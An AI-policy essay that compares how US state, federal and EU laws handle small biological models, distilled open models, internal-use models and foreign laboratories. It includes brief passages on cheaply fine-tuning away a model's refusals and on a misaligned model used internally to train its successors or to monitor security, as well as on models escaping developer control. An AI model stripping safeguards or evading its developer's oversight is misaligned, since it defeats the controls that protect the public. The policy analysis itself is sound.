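When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could make people feel safer than they were. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that small models built for special purposes might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

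Few of the bill's supporters thought Newsom meant what he said about small models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the governor had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before, and doubted that he would have signed a version with a lower threshold. The post also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping entry costs low for start-ups. Both replies are mostly about Newsom's motives, and his claim about small models could be true whatever his motives were.

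Before the veto, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had already given a better reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training costs fall as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. This has two effects. More developers can reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Because the biggest spenders benefit too, they stay ahead and usually encounter new dangers first, and smaller developers encounter the same dangers later.

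How long a smaller developer takes to catch up with a larger one depends on the gap in compute and the pace of efficiency gains. A developer that trains with 10^25 operations uses a hundredth of the compute of one that trains with 10^27. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smaller developer catches up with the larger one's present model in about four years, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year.

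Pilz and colleagues name some conditions that weaken their argument. A leader that publishes its model's weights removes the delay. Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, because extra ability stops mattering once a model does the task well enough. Their model compares developers on the same performance curve, but a laboratory that trains on DNA may be on a different one. Newsom's argument is most convincing in that case.

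### Biological models

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* defines AI-enabled biological tools as AI systems trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, to support biological research and engineering. Some predict the shape of a protein, while others help design new biological agents, potentially including viruses.

One of the largest is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released with several partners in early 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues put its training compute at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold and about 2% of the American one. At October 2026 rental prices, that much computing would cost roughly $4 million.

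President Biden's 2023 order would have covered a model like Evo 2. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, and Evo 2 used more than 22 times that. Epoch AI's survey *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model over the threshold, the 100-billion-parameter xTrimoPGLM-100B from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it.

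Growth in training compute alone may not bring biological models within the general thresholds soon. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train them had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years, but Evo 2 used only about four times as much as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training in mid-2023. A biological model that reached 10^26 operations might still fall outside the state laws, because its developer could argue that a model trained on one narrow kind of data is not a foundation model.

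RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, done with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The assessors rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern about misuse, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need individual follow-up. Several of the Red tools can help with tasks such as predicting mutations that let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

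A Red rating describes what a tool might contribute to an attack, but most of the work of an attack is done without the tool. Candace S.Y. (2026) stresses in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to a laboratory, and existing safeguards. These factors are a fair reason not to treat every protein model as a weapon.

However, general-purpose AI is eroding one of those barriers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports recent tests in which language-model agents could already choose and operate several biological tools. A user who could never have run such a tool may be able to ask an agent to do it. The danger then comes from the combination of agent and tool, which a law that examines models one at a time may miss. Caputo raises a similar problem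 with the EU's AI Act, whose systemic-risk rules refer to "models" although systems and agents may be becoming the more important source of risk.

Evo 2's developers tried to make their model safer by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes humans, animals and plants) out of its training data. This worked in their tests. The model's scores were unrelated to how well human-virus proteins function, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were essentially random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may undo this protection, and anyone can attempt that training because the developers published the weights, code and data.

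### Cheap, distilled and altered open models

Strong general-purpose models can also take relatively little compute to train. Brixi and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight language model from December 2024, took 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's upper threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which keeps the total low. The best open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by some months. If that gap holds, the public may be able to download a model with a dangerous ability within a year of a leading laboratory discovering that ability.

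Distillation is one method that can shorten the delay. The Center for Data Innovation also lists quantization, pruning (which removes parameters that contribute little) and sparse upcycling (which turns an ordinary trained model into a mixture of experts). Each lets a developer start from someone else's finished model and pay a small part of what that model cost. New York's original RAISE Act had a clause on distilled models, but the 2026 amendments deleted it.

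Changing an open model's behavior is cheaper still. Take the roughly 200,000 tokens at which, according to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to have an effect. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, training on that much text takes about 4 × 10^16 operations:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^5) ≈ 4.4 × 10^16

Under the EU's one-third rule, someone who modifies DeepSeek V3 becomes a provider at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes about one 25-millionth of that compute. A compute threshold low enough to catch this change would also catch student projects. It is more realistic to place a duty on the developer at the original release, when it can still test how easily others could remove the safeguards and decide whether to publish the weights.

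The Frontier Model Forum adds that frontier systems may help users restore abilities that a tool's developer filtered out, or build an approximate version of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source code. Safeguards that rely on users lacking skill will probably weaken as general models improve.

### Foreign laboratories with little revenue

The revenue condition in the state laws works poorly for developers that give their models away. A company that publishes its weights lets other businesses run the model and keep the income. It can have millions of users and still earn far less than $500 million, so it falls under the same rules as a start-up. The states' civil penalties don't apply to a company with so little revenue, and if it is abroad, it may also have no office or assets in the United States for a court to reach.

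The EU is somewhat better placed because its systemic-risk rules have no revenue test and require a provider based elsewhere to appoint an EU representative before it puts a model on the market. The Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model, which gives it leverage over a company that wants European customers but very little over one that uploads the weights and has no further involvement. Pilz and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible for the same reason.

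Lowering the revenue threshold from $500 million to, say, $50 million would do little about foreign laboratories that ignore the law, because they can ignore it at either threshold. Agreements between governments would help more, as would controls that work regardless of who built the model.

### Models kept for internal use

A developer can also use a powerful model without releasing it. Anthropic did something close to this in 2026 when it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to about 50 partners to find flaws in software. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organizations. The model could find those flaws well before the public could use it, so a trigger tied to release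 would have come too late.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how internal use could go wrong. A developer might run a model on the financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the other systems and staff involved. A model misaligned with its developer's aims might train its successors or monitor the company's cybersecurity, and one undetected failure could then spread to everything the company builds afterwards.

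The laws treat internal use unevenly. California requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the risks of internal use, but laboratories without revenue are exempt. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market. Under the Act's preamble, this includes a model that the company relies on to provide a service to others, but not one used for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory that uses its best model only for research is probably outside the EU's rules until it releases something.

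Two federal proposals from 2026 would go further. Anthropic's framework would require covered developers to include in their public risk reports any internal model that is "substantially riskier" than the ones they offer customers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), defines deployment to include internal use. It would also require companies to report confidentially each quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report important changes within four business days. A laboratory can meet ARI's trigger, 10^26 operations plus $100 million a year in spending on training, without selling anything.

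### Five cases under every law

The gaps are easier to see with invented cases. Suppose all of the following operate in every jurisdiction in the table:

- A university trains a model only on DNA, with 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights.
- A start-up distills a frontier chatbot into an open model, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.
- An investor-funded laboratory with no revenue trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and uses it only internally.
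- A foreign laboratory with $200 million in revenue trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access worldwide.
- An employer with 20 staff buys a tool that scores job applicants, and relies on the scores.

| Case | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University biology model | None | None | Probably none: above 10^23, but produces only DNA sequences | None | None |
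| Start-up's distilled open model | None | None | Copyright policy and training-data summary; risk duties only if the Commission designates it | None, unless sold for consequential decisions | None, unless sold for consequential decisions |
| Laboratory without revenue | All duties, because the run cost over $100 million | Lower tier; in practice, mainly incident reports | Probably none until it puts the model on the EU market | None | None |
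| Foreign laboratory | None | None | Systemic-risk duties, unless it successfully contests them | None, unless sold for consequential decisions | None, unless sold for consequential decisions |
| 20-person employer | None | None | Deployer duties once the postponed rules apply; lower maximum fine | Three duties lifted if it met the other conditions | All deployer duties from January 2027 |

The employer has clearer duties than anyone who built a possibly dangerous model. Colorado's law is right to give the employer these duties, because a rejected applicant needs an explanation from whoever made the decision. The problem is in the other rows, where the laws on mass-casualty risks put no risk duties on the university or the start-up and very few on the laboratory with the largest model.

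SB 1047 would have handled that laboratory better than its successors do, because its cost test was based on what the computing was worth, and a run of 10^27 operations is worth about $1.9 billion at October 2026 prices. The revoked federal order would have applied to the laboratory too. The university's model was also well above the order's biological threshold. But the order addressed "companies", so the university might have argued that it didn't have to report.

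The newer proposals from Anthropic and ARI close only one of these gaps. Both would cover the laboratory without revenue, because its $1.9 billion run exceeds their spending thresholds. Neither would cover the university or the start-up. The foreign laboratory's run would cost about $57 million, so neither proposal would cover that laboratory unless it spent more than $1 billion on research in total.

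### Capability triggers and the incentive not to test

A capability trigger would apply to a model because of what it can do, however little it cost. It suits the university case best. Candace S.Y. proposes linking capability thresholds to proportionate duties for everyone involved in biological AI. Benjamin Trump and colleagues want the trigger to specify the exact function of concern, such as a demonstrated ability to bypass a safeguard or to make a sensitive laboratory task easier. Precise triggers allow narrower restrictions, which a regulator can lift once the problem is fixed.

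But a law like this gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of "quite perverse incentives". They add in a footnote that a trigger for models that clearly show certain highly dangerous abilities might still be reasonable, if legislators write and apply it with caution.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a test costs $200,000, there is a 10% chance that it finds a dangerous ability, and the safeguards would then cost $5 million. On average, testing costs the developer

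$200,000 + 0.10 × $5 million = $700,000

A developer faces no legal penalty for skipping a voluntary test. A law could make the test compulsory, but to deter developers from skipping it, the expected penalty would have to exceed $700,000. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed $2.8 million, and the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

This suggests using a simple trigger to decide who must test and the test results to decide which safeguards apply, as Heim and Koessler recommend for compute. A developer can still run a poor test and report finding nothing, so an outside evaluator or a public agency would have to do at least some of the testing.

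The cost of testing is another problem for small developers. A training run of 10^24 operations costs about $2 million, so a $200,000 test would add a tenth to the university's computing bill. Public funding could cover the tests. A single test may not be enough to judge an open model, which others can train further. Benjamin Trump and colleagues argue that evaluators should also consider what a model could plausibly do after training on additional biological data.

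Anthropic's framework says that as dangerous models take less compute to train, "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities", but it names no test or date. ARI similarly would have the regulator adopt a "workable" capability definition in time, with help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both groups would start with compute because it is available now. That is defensible for the largest developers, but it leaves out small biological models until a capability threshold is adopted.

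### Designation and lower lines for biology

A regulator with the power to designate individual models could act on the start-up's distilled model immediately. The European Commission has that power, but only over general-purpose models, and it can designate only the models it knows about. RAND is building an observatory that could help regulators learn of more models. It would search for new biological tools, screen their technical descriptions and pass the worrying ones to experts.

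Designation works badly once the weights are public, because putting duties on the developer does not retrieve copies that users have already downloaded. Users have downloaded the Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from one hosting site alone, according to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later*.

Discretion also makes the rules less predictable. ARI complains that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." A designation power needs published criteria and a way to appeal, and the EU's version has both.

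A lower compute line for biology would give developers more certainty. The obvious starting point is the old order's line of 10^23 operations, but Epoch AI found that its wording left a gap because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included proteins and genes, probably fell outside it because most of that data was text. The training data for a model that used 10^25 operations could include every known protein sequence and still be mostly text.

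A legislature could close that gap by counting only the compute used to train on biological data. If a tenth of the compute in a 10^25-operation training run went to biological sequences, the count would be 10^24 operations, ten times the old threshold, regardless of what else the model was trained on.

The line would still be a crude guide to danger. It would cover Evo 2, whose developers removed the most worrying data, and miss a model trained on data about dangerous viruses using 5 × 10^22 operations. That is tolerable if the line triggers only a short report or a basic test, but using it to require expensive safeguards would burden a lot of harmless medical research.

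### Duties on data and DNA

The Evo 2 results suggest that a biological model's training data can matter more than how much compute it uses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) therefore proposes controls on the data. Experts would first agree on which types of data are most likely to enable misuse. Holders of that data would then keep it in secure research environments and track access, much as laboratories must register certain pathogens. These controls would apply to the university as well as to a large company.

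According to the proposal, data is a good point of control because producing it takes money and expertise, while AI is getting easier to obtain. Narrow rules would also not affect most research. Only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, by Epoch AI's count, and only some of those viruses cause disease.

The controls would work best for data from new experiments, because much of the existing data is already public. Benjamin Trump and colleagues suggest that large collections of ordinary genomes may also contribute to dangerous abilities. If so, a list that covers only pathogen data would leave out relevant data.

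Someone with a dangerous design still has to make it. Many would order the DNA from a company, which can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. This screening works whether the design came from a frontier model, a university tool or a textbook, so it covers all the biological gaps in the table.

In the United States, the 2023 executive order created a screening rule for federally funded research, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains, but screening is still not mandatory across the whole private market, according to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. A buyer refused by one company may therefore find another that doesn't screen orders.

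Screening software also needs constant updating. Benjamin Trump and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI protein-design tools strained the software, and its makers could strengthen it when warned early. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), based on a RAND report with nine measures, places screening within a wider effort by government, scientists, public-health bodies and technology companies. None of these measures helps against a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, which need separate defenses.

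### When dangerous capability is everywhere

All the developer-based remedies work only if a regulator can find the developers. Regulators may no longer be able to do so once models well behind the frontier are dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for that case. They expect the number of firms with such models to grow too quickly for a separate law to keep up, and they doubt that limits on owning powerful models would work for long without close cooperation between governments.

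The defenses they favor for critical infrastructure would probably rely partly on frontier models. The second part of Anthropic's framework covers resilience, which is meant to work "wherever the capability originates".

The thresholds for large developers therefore have a more modest purpose than preventing every disaster. If the largest models are usually the first to have a dangerous capability, requiring developers to test them and report the results can warn everyone else. Pilz and colleagues think the value of that warning depends on how long the capability takes to spread and on whether governments use the time. Anthropic's partners used their advance warning to look for software flaws. The White House's voluntary scheme of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Benjamin Trump and colleagues consider that useful for software but too short for biological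 risks, which may take months just to assess.
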